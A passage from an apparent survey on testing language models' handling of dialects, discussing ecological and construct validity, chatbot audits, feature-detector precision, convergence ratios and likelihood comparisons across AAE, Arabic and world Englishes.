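The reverse task avoids the spelling problem. The models had to define dialect words in Standard German, and another model judged whether the meaning was right. Average accuracy was 4.24%, compared with 86.89% for English words. The best model, Llama-3.3 70B, reached 6.27%, which rose to 9.24% when it was shown 50 dictionary entries spelled similarly to the test word. The models therefore do lack most of this vocabulary, although the comparison with English probably makes the dialect gap look larger than a comparison with Standard German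 would. Bui and colleagues tested only single words, so a model that failed here might still produce some of the dialect's grammar or pronunciation in a full sentence.

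## What ecological validity means for a dialect test

A dialect test has ecological validity to the extent that its conditions and results carry over to the real situations its designers want to know about. Suppose a company wants to know how its chatbot answers AAE speakers who ask about late deliveries. Sending the chatbot such questions, worded as those customers would word them, has high ecological validity for this purpose. Having the same model write tweets in AAE has very little, however accurately the company measures the tweets.

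The psychologist Egon Brunswik originally used the term more narrowly, for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. In an example from *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, an observer guesses someone's age partly from grey hair, and the ecological validity of that cue is how closely grey hair correlates with people's actual ages. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that later researchers confused this idea with Brunswik's concept of representative design, which requires researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people.

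Holleman and colleagues also complain that researchers dismiss experiments as ecologically invalid without saying which real situation they have in mind. They recommend naming the situation instead of appealing to "the real world". This is good advice for dialect tests, because a test can be realistic for one use of a chatbot, such as shopping, but not for another, such as homework or fiction.

A benchmark that keeps only hard questions also departs from representative design. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, tested each candidate prompt on a model, then revised or discarded any that the model answered perfectly. This is an efficient way to find gaps in a model's knowledge, but the resulting scores can't measure how often the model would fail an ordinary Saudi user.

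### Construct validity and generalization

Construct validity is whether a score measures the ability it is named after. A test can use realistic material and still lack it. When Kou and colleagues ran their feature-detecting programs on real messages to ChatGPT, a panel of annotators confirmed only 3 of 18 sampled hits. Many of the false hits came from code, names and templates for creative writing, so counting hits would not have measured dialect even though the messages were real.

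Ecological validity is separate from generalization to other models or dialects. A realistic, accurate test of one chatbot's AAE may not predict how another chatbot handles AAE, or how the same chatbot handles Singlish.

*DiaLLM* (2026), a project that adapts open models to English dialects, has limitations of all three kinds. The researchers rewarded the model during training for using features from a list, then measured its output with the same list. A higher score might therefore show only that the model had learned to satisfy the list, which is a problem of construct validity. Their dialect texts are mostly formal or semi-formal, such as legal proceedings and scripted broadcasts, so the results may not carry over to casual messages. They also evaluated the writing of only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Testing more models would help show whether the results generalize to other models, but the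 texts would still be mostly formal.

### The observer's paradox

Linguists who study everyday speech most want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them, but they have to observe people to find out. Labov called this the observer's paradox in *Some principles of linguistic methodology*. People speak more formally when someone is studying their speech because they pay more attention to it, and even a tape recorder has some of this effect.

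According to Labov, when speakers of a low-status dialect answer direct questions about it, their answers shift irregularly, sometimes toward the standard variety and sometimes away from it. A linguist can't simply correct for the shift, because its direction is unpredictable.

Labov's solution was to make people forget the interview, for example by asking whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed. One eighteen-year-old from New York began with a careful account of his maritime training, but when he reached the moment his safety rope gave way, his pronunciation became more casual and he started using negative concord. Labov also recorded groups of friends, whose relationships with one another influenced their speech more than the microphone did. De Timmerman and colleagues chose their human data with similar care, using only the 48 interviews in their source collection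 in which an African American interviewer had a close relationship with the speaker.

Like a speaker in an interview, a prompted model can use many styles, and any one prompt reveals only some of them. Asking for a dialect may also change the language it uses. But an observer can affect a model only through its input. A researcher can therefore study a model without influencing its replies, which a linguist cannot do with a human speaker, by sending exactly what an ordinary user would send, with the same system prompt, conversation history and settings. The replies then follow the same probabilities as they would for that user.

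In principle, researchers can therefore avoid the paradox when they test models, but they may not know a chatbot's system prompt or how its users write. If they ask people to supply messages, the paradox returns, because those people know that a researcher will read what they write.

The comparison also fails because Labov was looking for the vernacular, the style in which a person pays least attention to speech, and a model has no obvious equivalent. De Timmerman and colleagues used transcripts to avoid the usual chatbot register, but a test of how chatbots answer their users should include that register. Replacing a chat with a transcript makes such a test less like everyday chatbot use, whereas a linguist who records friends together gets closer to everyday speech.

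### Auditing a deployed chatbot

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, apply ecological validity to products people already use. They distinguish between auditing a language model and auditing an application built on it, such as a shopping assistant, which may have its own instructions, data and safeguards. They argue that existing methods for finding dialect bias in models don't transfer straightforwardly to applications.

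One of these methods is matched guise probing, in which Hofmann and colleagues gave models paired tweets in AAE and Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. In one scenario, the model had to choose whether a tweet's author should receive life in prison or the death penalty. Harvey and colleagues consider this reasonable for studying a model's associations, but customers don't normally paste tweets into a shopping assistant or ask it to judge the people who wrote them.

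Harvey and colleagues also found a problem with the tweets themselves. The crowdworkers who wrote the Standard English versions were told to correct punctuation, expand acronyms and remove emoticons. They were also told to keep most swear words, but they often deleted them. In over 10% of pairs, a search for common swear words found more in the AAE tweet than in its Standard English version. A model that judged the AAE writers more harshly might have been reacting to profanity or informality. This is a failure of construct validity, which Harvey and colleagues call substantive validity, and it would remain even if people did send such tweets to chatbots.

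Harvey and colleagues propose a five-step framework for finding quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system works less well for some people than for others. An auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic prompts for it, produces versions in different dialects, collects the responses and compares their quality. The researchers regard prompts from dialect speakers as the gold standard. Where these are too expensive to collect, they suggest starting with the company's sample prompts and converting them with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. They advise against using language models for the conversion because these exaggerate dialect features.

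Researchers tried the framework on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They rewrote questions that Amazon had published, some of them from real shoppers, in five dialects and in less formal styles, for a total of 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's phone app. For questions about a specific product, Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time when the question included the copula, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" Without it, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed on 25 of 36 prompts (69%), searching for other products instead of answering.

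The setting and the task in this audit were highly realistic, but the dialect was less so. Many Chicano English prompts were identical to the originals, while some Appalachian English prompts changed so much that Harvey and colleagues discarded them and tried again. They therefore describe such results as evidence of bias against text written in a dialect, not against its speakers.

The audit recorded only whether Rufus's answers were wrong or unsure, so Rufus could have received a perfect score while answering everyone in Standard English. A tester could measure spontaneous dialect use by following the same steps but counting dialect features in the responses.

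### Realistic requests and unrealistic questions

Whether a prompt mentions dialect doesn't determine whether it is realistic. A screenwriter might ask a chatbot for a scene between two sisters from Atlanta, with the dialogue in AAE, and this would be an ordinary use of a chatbot. Dunlap and McCoy mention script generation as a reason to study whether models can imitate natural speech. A test of how well a model serves this screenwriter would need to ask for AAE explicitly.

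Dunlap and McCoy's prompts ask for a long life story or 250 tweets at once, and a screenwriter is unlikely to want either. A more realistic test would ask for a short scene with named characters, then perhaps for revisions. It would be as explicit as the tweet prompt but have higher ecological validity for screenwriting.

Machine-converted questions, by contrast, can avoid requesting AAE but still sound unnatural. In Kou and colleagues' question about theater tickets, the user writes "Do y'all have any tips on how to handle this situation?" "Y'all" normally addresses more than one person, so it is an odd way to address a chatbot. The program seems to have replaced "you" regardless of who was being addressed. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they neither had the converted requests rated for naturalness nor matched their feature rates to those of authentic text, so models might respond differently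 to real users.

De Timmerman and colleagues give another reason to test without a request. They argue that having to ask for accommodation would burden speakers whom these systems already disadvantage. Their argument is about how chatbots ought to work, while ecological validity depends on what users do, so the argument would still apply if most AAE speakers did ask.

### Where the input comes from

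Testers can draw on several sources for dialect input that doesn't ask the model to use dialect. More realistic sources generally offer less control, which is the ability to change the dialect while keeping everything else the same.

| Source of input | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' letters, texts and posts | Authentic dialect, but written to other people | Low: topic and tone vary, and there is usually no Standard English version |
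| Song lyrics in an instruction template | Authentic but stylized words in an artificial task | Moderate: the instruction stays the same, but the lyrics vary |
| Paired rewrites by native speakers | Plausible dialect, but written for a study | Fairly high: the content matches, though the tone may not |
| Chat logs | Messages that people really sent to a chatbot | Low: dialect is rare, and the writer's background is often unknown |
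| Casual Standard English questions | Realistic for many users, but without dialect | High: a tester can match their content and formality to a dialect message |
| Machine-converted questions | Often unnatural | High: the tester chooses which features to change |

*DialectGen* (2025) is a tightly controlled test of models that generate images and other media from text. The prompts in each pair differ by a single dialect word. The researchers kept a pair only if two dialect speakers agreed that the prompts meant the same thing and that the dialect version was unambiguous. This makes it easy to attribute a difference in output to the dialect word. But someone who uses one dialect word is likely to use other features of the dialect too, and the test leaves those out.

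According to *Keep it real*, Brunswik objected to this kind of control because experiments with a few hand-picked variables often fail to isolate them and can combine them in ways that don't occur naturally. A machine-converted question can have this problem if it puts casual AAE grammar into the wording of a formal email. The model's reply might then depend on the strange mixture as much as on the dialect.

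Messages that speakers wrote to one another avoid such mixtures, but they may not give a chatbot anything to do. Kou and colleagues sent models 225 AAE tweets and their Standard English translations. For one version of OLMo-2-7B, they excluded 22% of the pairs because the model refused to answer at least one text in each. It refused the Standard English translations more often (17%) than the AAE tweets (12%), so dialect alone can't explain the refusals. A friend can reply to a remark about someone's day, but a chatbot may treat it as a failed request because it contains no question.

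Song lyrics have the same problem, and a tester may solve it by adding an instruction such as "Explain what these lines mean." This gives the model a clear task but surrounds the dialect with Standard English. It also makes the dialect something to analyze rather than the user's own voice, as it would be in a conversation. De Timmerman and colleagues add that lyrics and social media posts are often stylized or performative. A songwriter may use "ain't" for rhythm or to create a persona, so its rate in lyrics is a poor guide to its rate in everyday questions.

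Paired rewrites let a tester use ordinary questions while keeping the content the same, but it matters who writes them. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which human-written AAE versions of reasoning problems lowered models' performance considerably more than versions with features inserted by rule. Machine conversion may therefore underestimate how differently models treat real dialect. Human rewriters can change more than the dialect, as the crowdworkers did when they deleted swear words, so a second speaker of the dialect should check each rewrite.

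Chat logs provide the most direct evidence of what people send to chatbots, but dialect is hard to find in them. Kou and colleagues searched 162,842 opening messages in English from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. After correcting for false hits, they estimated that about 0.12% of the messages (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.25%), or roughly 200, contained one of the AAE features they had checked.

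This figure probably understates how many of the writers speak AAE. Kou and colleagues' programs could not reliably detect null copula, and a message by an AAE speaker may contain no dialect features. The researchers also excluded messages that had fewer than 20 words or were labelled toxic. Harvey and colleagues note that filters for harmful content disproportionately remove text by or about minorities, so the toxicity filter may have removed some AAE. Even so, a tester would have to read a great many messages to collect a few hundred in AAE.

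Casual Standard English questions are easy to collect and serve as a comparison. If a model replies more casually to "I ain't got no warranty" than to "I do not have a warranty", it may be responding to the informality rather than to AAE. Testing "I don't have a warranty lol" as well helps separate the two. Kou and colleagues included informal Standard English requests for this reason, and Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing AAE tweets with other people's equally informal tweets rather than polished translations.

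### How people write to chatbots

How a dialect speaker writes to friends may not predict how they write to a chatbot. People adjust their language to their listeners, as Foxy Boston did with her two interviewers. A chatbot is an unfamiliar kind of listener that usually answers in Standard English. Some users may treat it like a stranger or an official. Others may type short commands, as they would into a search engine, which leaves few places for dialect features to appear.

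Users may also avoid dialect because it has caused problems before. A shopper who types "This jacket machine washable?" and gets a list of other jackets has good reason to include "is" next time. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating, both when the tools failed to recognize AAE and when they tried to imitate it. Such experiences could lead people to write in Standard English, but the low rate in WildChat could also reflect who used the service or what they used it for.

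If users do adapt in this way, a realistic test based on today's chat logs would contain little dialect. The chatbot might then appear to serve AAE speakers well when they have actually learned to work around its failures. To find out how it would treat people if they wrote more freely, a tester needs messages with more dialect than the logs contain, and should say that the test represents this situation.

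Harvey and colleagues leave open how closely converted prompts match what dialect speakers type. Researchers could find out by giving speakers a practical task, such as choosing a laptop with a chatbot's help, and telling them only afterwards that the study is about dialect. Asking them to "write a question in AAE" would be quicker, but Labov's work on direct questions suggests that it could shift their language toward or away from the standard.

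## Counting dialect features that nobody asked for

When a prompt doesn't ask for AAE, most replies contain little or no dialect, so a tester has to decide whether a few features are evidence of spontaneous use. A tester who uses the simplest measures can easily mistake an echo of the user's words, or an error in the counting program, for such use.

### Retained and introduced features

The retention rate is the number of dialect features in the replies divided by the number in the users' messages. Fleisig and colleagues calculated it for the ten varieties in their study. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety, sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in that variety, and had two reviewers note which features appeared in each message and reply. The AAE messages contained 63 features and the replies contained 2, a retention rate of 3%.

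The rate for Standard American English was 78%, but this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was adapting to American users. The American features include the "-s" in "that helps", which almost any Standard English text contains. A model that always wrote Standard English, whatever variety the user wrote in, would retain most of these features. To measure adaptation, a tester also needs to know what the model writes when the user writes in a different variety.

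When a model's reply retains a dialect feature, the model may only be repeating words from the message. One Kenyan message mentioned "beer, music, and nyawa-choma" (grilled meat), and GPT-3.5's reply included "beer, music, and nyama choma". Fleisig and colleagues found that the retained features were mostly distinctive words like this one, which the model often repeated from the message.

They therefore also counted introduced features, which appear in a reply but not in the message it answers. GPT-3.5 introduced none from the eight nonstandard varieties. An introduced feature is good evidence of spontaneous use because the model can't have copied it from the message, but the measure misses some cases where the model applies a dialect's grammar itself. Suppose a user writes "I ain't got no warranty" and the model answers "Ain't nothing wrong with the charger." The model has built a new sentence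 with negative concord, but the feature counts as retained because the user's message already had it. A message with many dialect features therefore leaves fewer for the model to introduce.

### Rates per sentence and per opportunity

A feature rate describes the language of the replies themselves, so a tester can compare it with human writing. Sentence length can make a large difference to per-sentence rates such as Dunlap and McCoy's. In their human data, interview sentences average about 60 characters and tweet sentences about 35, so habitual "be" is 1.5 times as common in the tweets per sentence but about 2.6 times as common per character. Gemma's and Llama's interview sentences are also 13% and 22% longer than the human ones, so the per-sentence rates make these models' underuse of some features look slightly smaller than it is.

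Dividing by the number of words corrects for length, but Mehl points out in *Measuring lexical co-occurrence statistics against a part-of-speech baseline* that counting every word makes the denominator too high, because not every word is an opportunity for the form to occur. Habitual "be", for example, can only appear where someone describes a habit, and habits come up far more often in some kinds of text than in others. The invented figures below show how this difference can reverse a comparison.

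| | Interviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sentences about a present habit | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, sentences with habitual "be" | 8 | 25 |
| Rate per 1,000 sentences | 8 | 25 |
| Rate per opportunity | 40% | 25% |

The tweets have three times as many uses of habitual "be" per sentence as the interviews, but only because they describe habits five times as often. When the interviewees describe a habit, they are more likely to use "be" than the tweeters are. *Variationist Analysis* notes that, in general, an overall frequency can't show which of several explanations is correct without the context of each occurrence.

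The problem is especially serious for chatbots. Laptop advice may consist mostly of instructions such as "Check the fan", which have no place for a null copula. If a tester compared the per-sentence rate of null copulas in such advice with the rate in life-story interviews, even a fluent AAE speaker giving the advice would seem to avoid the dialect.

Sociolinguists deal with this by counting opportunities to use a feature. Labov's principle of accountability requires an analyst to include every place where a form could have occurred, even if the speaker used something else. Rickford's figures for the null copula (a missing "is" or "are") after pronouns and nouns are rates calculated this way. This takes more work because, as Wallis explains, the researcher has to infer what else people could have written. That is fairly easy for the null copula, since the alternative is a visible "is" or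 "are". It is harder for habitual "be", because "My laptop shuts off" is an opportunity only if the writer means that it happens regularly.

### The convergence ratio

Kou and colleagues combine a rate per opportunity with a comparison between paired requests. They wrote 287 first-person requests for things such as advice, explanations, opinions and small talk. A program then produced a version of each request in Standard American English and in six other varieties, including AAE, Singlish and British English. The open models answered each version six times, giving 1,722 replies per variety.

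A second program looks for two things in each text. Realizations are places where the text uses a dialect feature, such as "You don't have no warranty". What Kou and colleagues call opportunities are places where the standard form appears instead, such as "You don't have any warranty". Adding the two gives all the places where a feature could have occurred, which is what "opportunity" normally means. The variety density is the share of those places where the text uses the dialect feature:

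variety density = realizations ÷ (realizations + opportunities)

Kou and colleagues use the replies to the Standard English version of each request as a baseline. They calculate the convergence ratio by dividing the difference in density between the two sets of replies by the difference in density between the two sets of requests. The densities in this example are invented.

| | AAE version | Standard English version | Difference |
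|---|---|---|---|
| Average density of requests | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Average density of replies | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.033, so only about 3% of the difference between the requests reappears in the replies. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and a ratio of 0 would mean that they don't differ at all. A negative ratio would mean that AAE users got replies with less AAE than Standard English users did.

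The ratio is based on differences, so it doesn't show how much dialect a model uses. A model that wrote heavy AAE to every user, with reply densities of 0.30 and 0.30, would score 0 even though nobody asked it to use the dialect. A model with densities of 0.90 and 0.30 would score 1, the same as a model that matched each user exactly. Testers should therefore report both reply densities along with the ratio.

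Density is also unreliable when a reply has few places where a feature could appear. With only one such place, the density can only be 0 or 1. Kou and colleagues therefore use densities only where at least 60% of replies have three or more such places. Replies often fall short of this for British spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, so for those three they calculate the ratio from features per 100 words. For AAE, the two methods give similar results.

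### Phrases copied from the user

Suppose a user writes "I ain't got no warranty" and the model replies, "Since you ain't got no warranty, try a local repair shop." The reply contains "ain't" and negative concord, but the model may have copied both from the request. Kou and colleagues exclude any words in a reply that belong to a four-word sequence also found in the request, along with anything in quotation marks. Here the filter removes "ain't got no warranty", and the remaining words are all Standard English.

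Without this filter, a few echoes could greatly inflate the ratio. In the invented example, suppose the density of 0.03 comes from 3 realizations in 100 places. If ten replies also repeated "ain't got no warranty", each echo would add two realizations, for a total of 20. The density would rise to 23 out of 120, or 0.19, and the ratio would rise from 0.033 to about 0.30, even though the model had written no more AAE of its own.

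The filter misses shorter echoes, such as a single "y'all", and removes some phrases that a speaker of the dialect might naturally repeat. It made little difference in this study because the models rarely copied. For OLMo-2-7B after preference optimization, the AAE ratio was 0.001 with or without the filter.

### Detector errors on rare features

All of these measures need a detector, usually a program that searches for each feature. Deas and colleagues used simple search patterns to make sure their collection of texts included AAE. One pattern for negative concord looks for "n't" followed directly by a word that starts with "no". It finds "don't nobody", but it also matches "didn't notice" and misses "I don't never have no problems". These errors matter little when a researcher is only collecting examples, but they would distort a count.

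Deas and colleagues also had a rule that counts "be" as habitual unless an auxiliary verb or preposition comes before it in the clause. It correctly accepts "He be eating" and rejects "Should he be eating?" As described, though, it would wrongly accept "Be sure to back up your files", a common kind of sentence in chatbot advice. It would also wrongly reject "He don't be eating", which is how AAE speakers negate habitual "be".

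Researchers therefore need to check their detectors, and accuracy is a poor measure when a feature is rare. Dunlap and McCoy report an accuracy of 0.99 for habitual "be" on about 500 hand-labelled interview sentences. Their detector found the feature in about 0.3% of interview sentences. At that rate, a detector that never fired would be about 99.7% accurate, and a random sample of 500 sentences would contain only one or two examples. An accuracy of 0.99 allows about five errors, so their detector could have missed every example. It may well work much better than that, but we can't tell from its accuracy. The 0.3% figure is also uncertain, because it depends on the same detector.

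Precision and recall are more informative than accuracy. Precision is the share of a detector's hits that are correct, and recall is the share of real instances that it finds. Suppose 10,000 sentences contain 30 examples of habitual "be", and a detector finds 24 of them but flags 76 other sentences. Its accuracy is 99.2% and its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 24%. A researcher who counted all 100 hits as real would report more than three times the true number.

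De Timmerman and colleagues report both precision and recall for language models used as detectors. With the researchers' own prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had a recall of 0.95 but a precision of only 0.49, so it found nearly all the features, but about half its hits were false. The researchers then had each model write its own detection prompts, telling it to avoid false positives. GPT-4.1 mini's precision rose from 0.51 to 0.61, but its recall fell from 0.92 to 0.75. For Gemini with reasoning, precision rose from 0.74 to 0.85 with almost no loss of recall.

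Precision also depends on how common the feature is. A detector might find 90% of real instances and wrongly flag 0.5% of other sentences. If 10% of sentences contain the feature, about 95% of its hits will be correct, but if only 0.1% do, that drops to about 15%. A detector that works well on requested AAE may therefore produce mostly false hits on default replies if the feature is much rarer there.

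Kou and colleagues' detectors were less precise on default replies than on artificial test sentences. On the test sentences, half of which contained the feature, the detectors they kept for grammatical features had a precision of at least 0.99. A panel of at least five annotators with PhD-level training then labeled samples of real output. On requested replies, the panel and the detectors agreed about whether a feature was present in 28 of 30 cases, and the panel confirmed 6 of the 7 hits. On default replies, it confirmed only 6 of 14 hits. All four hits for "ain't" were correct, but none of the four for negative concord were. These samples are small, and the annotators reached their labels through discussion, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently.

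The false hits on negative concord are a concern because that feature made up 88% of the AAE hits in replies from post-trained models. The paired design cancels out most of the false hits, since the detectors found 146 hits in 30,996 replies to AAE requests and 121 in the same number of replies to the Standard English versions. But the remaining difference of 25 could also be errors. If a model wrote more casually to AAE users, for example, and the detector produced more false hits on casual writing, the errors would not cancel.

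Kou and colleagues excluded features whose detectors fired on more than 2% of replies to Standard English requests. The detector for null copula, as in "Your battery dying", fired on as many as 51% of these replies, and the one for missing "-s", as in "my sister, who keep dragging me", on as many as 59%. The AAE ratio therefore covers only "ain't", perfective "done", negative concord, "y'all", and "finna" or "gon". Habitual "be" counts only in the test of requested replies. A model could use the excluded features and still have a ratio near zero.

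### Comparing the probabilities of sentences

A likelihood test needs no detector because the model doesn't have to write anything. The researcher gives the model two versions of a sentence, with no request for a dialect in the prompt, and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what comes before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for the whole sentence, and dividing by the number of pieces keeps longer sentences from scoring lower because of their length.

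The two sentences have to mean nearly the same thing. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why with a formula for the probability of a string of words, s:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is a message that someone might want to express, and g is whether they express it grammatically. The sum covers every possible message, expressed with and without errors. A sentence can therefore be improbable because its grammar is unusual or because people rarely have reason to say it. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. A difference in probability between two sentences isn't much evidence about their grammar unless they express the same message.

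Hu and colleagues assume a single grammar and treat departures from it as errors. In a dialect pair, each sentence is grammatical in its own variety. If the model gives the dialect sentence a lower probability, it may be treating that sentence as a mistake or as a valid but less common way of writing.

Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, added a third version of each sentence to separate these possibilities. They compared Cairene Arabic, the prestigious dialect of Cairo, with Sa'idi Arabic, which is widely spoken in Egypt but often stereotyped as rural and uneducated. They took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi texts and usually changed one Sa'idi feature to its Cairene equivalent. In the third version, they replaced the feature with a meaningless form. For example, both dialects mark the future tense with a prefix, though its form differs.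 The third version replaced that prefix with "d", which doesn't mark the future in any Arabic dialect. If a model treated Sa'idi forms as errors, it should assign them no higher probability than the meaningless forms.

The researchers tested 134 sets of sentences on five models. Four of them, all developed for Arabic, gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time and the nonsense version about 2% of the time. For Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 50% and 11%. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the nonsense version in around 90% of cases. The models therefore distinguished Sa'idi from nonsense but generally gave Cairene a higher probability, even though the rest of the sentence usually came from a Sa'idi text, where the Cairene form was out of place.

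Eida and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that Sa'idi falls roughly midway between Cairene and nonsense. They tested whether it was closer to one or the other and found a significant difference for only one model, but the lack of a significant difference for the other models doesn't show that the distances are equal.

The researchers also compared Modern Standard Arabic with translations into the dialects of Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan, a city in the Sa'idi-speaking south. Modern Standard Arabic ranked first for every model except NileChat-4B, which had extra training on Egyptian Arabic. Among the three dialects, Aswan's ranked first and Cairo's last, which fits less well with a general preference for Cairo's dialect. But these were complete translations that could differ in several words, so the ranking may reflect word choice more than dialect. Closer matching between the translations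 would reduce this problem.

A likelihood test gives precise results for particular forms, but a chatbot's reply also depends on the conversation and on its usual way of answering. A model might assign a reasonably high probability to a Sa'idi sentence within a Sa'idi text and still never write one to a user. The test also requires the model's probabilities for text the researcher supplies, and companies often don't provide these for their chatbots.

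Eida and colleagues' second experiment suggests that likelihood results don't reliably predict other behavior either. They put the same kinds of features into multiple-choice questions and tested three of the models. Jais-2-8B, one of the models with a strong preference for Cairene, did worse with Sa'idi on most of the tests. On one test, its accuracy was 57.2% with several Cairene features and 53.3% with several Sa'idi ones.

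NileChat-4B preferred Cairene about as strongly, but its results were less consistent. On a test written in Modern Standard Arabic, it answered 45.9% of questions correctly with a single Cairene feature and 45.3% with a single Sa'idi one. Of the questions it got right in the Cairene version, it got 30% wrong in the Sa'idi version. Of those it got right in the Sa'idi version, it got 28% wrong in the Cairene version. Because these rates are similar, most of the changes reflect the model's sensitivity to wording rather than a disadvantage for Sa'idi.

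## How models answer people who write in dialect

Researchers who say chatbots answer everyone in the standard variety usually cite the first of two studies in Fleisig and colleagues' 2024 paper. That study tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Newer evidence supports the result for AAE but not for every variety. ChatGPT also copies some aspects of its users' style more than people copy one another's.

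### GPT-3.5's replies to ten Englishes

Fleisig and colleagues wanted informal messages by native speakers, similar to what people might send a chatbot. They used personal letters in Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan and Nigerian English, correspondence in Scottish English, Singaporean text messages, AAE tweets, and Reddit posts about American and British cities. In the system prompt, they instructed GPT-3.5 to reply to the sender as the message's recipient. They didn't ask for dialect, but this setup arguably encourages it more than an ordinary chat does, because someone who gets a personal letter from Nairobi may well speak Kenyan English too.

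The two reviewers checked about 50 messages and replies per variety for ten features each, and they agreed almost perfectly. The table shows the averages of their counts, so one figure includes half a feature.

| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Retention rate | Nonstandard or regional features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78% | (mostly general standard grammar) |
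| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% | British words |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% | Borrowed words, Indian uses of English words, "off" after verbs |
| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% | Borrowed words |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10% | Borrowed words, missing articles, extra "-ing" forms |
| Irish | 26 | 1 | 4% | A borrowed word ("craic") |
| AAE | 63 | 2 | 3% | AAE words |
| Scottish | 37 | 1 | 3% | A borrowed word ("Hogmanay") |
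| Singaporean | 40 | 1 | 3% | A borrowed word ("ahma") |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% | None listed |

Standard English grammar inflates the rates for the two standard varieties. The average American message had about six of the ten features on its list, while the average AAE message had just over one. Nine British features remained, but eight of them are also standard in American English.

Vocabulary allows a fairer comparison. British words such as "flat" appeared in about 32 messages and 16 replies, or roughly half as many replies as messages. Borrowed words in Indian English appeared in 17 messages and 7 replies, or about 41% as many. The rate for British English is still higher, but by far less than the overall rates suggest. Other varieties had lower rates. AAE words appeared in 16 messages and 2 replies, and Scottish borrowings in about 21 messages and 1 reply.

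Nonstandard grammar in the messages almost never appeared in the replies. About 15 AAE messages had a null copula and about 10 had a verb without its third-person ending, as in "Emanda don't consider", but no reply had either. The exceptions were a few replies to Kenyan and Indian messages, such as one containing "you are trusting in God", where an American would probably write "you trust".

The published counts leave a little doubt about whether GPT-3.5 introduced no features from the eight nonstandard varieties. The replies contained one Jamaican feature, which is listed as neither retained nor introduced. Even if GPT-3.5 introduced it, one feature in about 50 replies would not change the conclusion.

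Retention was higher for varieties with more potential speakers, which Fleisig and colleagues suggest may reflect the amount of training data. The evidence for this is weak because they used whole national populations to estimate the number of speakers of most varieties, and five of the eight retention rates are based on only one or two surviving features.

The replies also differed from the messages in spelling, even when people wrote in Standard British English, a prestigious variety. British spellings appeared in 45% of those messages but only about 5% of the replies, while American spellings rose from 4% to 33%. More than half of the Irish and Scottish messages used British spelling, but almost none of the replies to them did.

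The preference for American English persists in models newer than GPT-3.5. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) tested a range of models with prompts that asked for answers of about 50 words in either "English" or "British English". American English was the dominant default when the prompt said only "English". Asking for British English generally shifted the answers toward it, but didn't consistently remove the American preference.

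In their second study, Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers to judge GPT-3.5's plain replies. Speakers of the eight nonstandard varieties rated the replies to their own varieties as 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than American and British speakers rated theirs. They also rated the model's comprehension 9% lower. AAE speakers, however, rated the replies as no more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did.

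Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so some of these differences may arise because different people use a five-point scale differently, or because some replies answered letters and others answered Reddit posts. The ratings also don't show that the lack of dialect in the replies caused the complaints, since a reply can be condescending in any variety.

### Newer chatbots and the exception of Nigerian Pidgin

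Kou and colleagues ran a much more recent test on October 2, 2026. They sent 100 of their requests to five deployed chatbots, in Standard English and several other varieties, without a system prompt. Each chatbot answered each version once. The table gives the convergence ratio, roughly the share of the difference between the dialect and Standard English requests that reappears in the replies.

| Chatbot | AAE | Informal Standard English | British spelling | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
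|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.187 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -0.003 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.190 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

None of the chatbots adapted noticeably to AAE. DeepSeek had the highest ratio, but less than 1% of the difference between the requests reappeared in its replies. Because there was one reply per request, the small gaps between the chatbots' AAE figures and the minus sign in Claude's are probably due to chance.

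The open models that Kou and colleagues ran themselves, including versions of OLMo, Qwen and Mistral, behaved the same way. No final release had an AAE ratio above 0.006 after post-training. One of the smallest, OLMo-2-1B, answered the AAE question about theater tickets with advice to "schedule a private conversation" with the sister. The reply used entirely standard grammar and read much like the model's reply to the Standard English version.

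The machine-converted requests sound unnatural in places, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers sent real AAE tweets to five series of open models, the ratio did not exceed 0.017 at any stage after pretraining. The AAE ratio also leaves out null copula and habitual "be", which is a more serious limitation.

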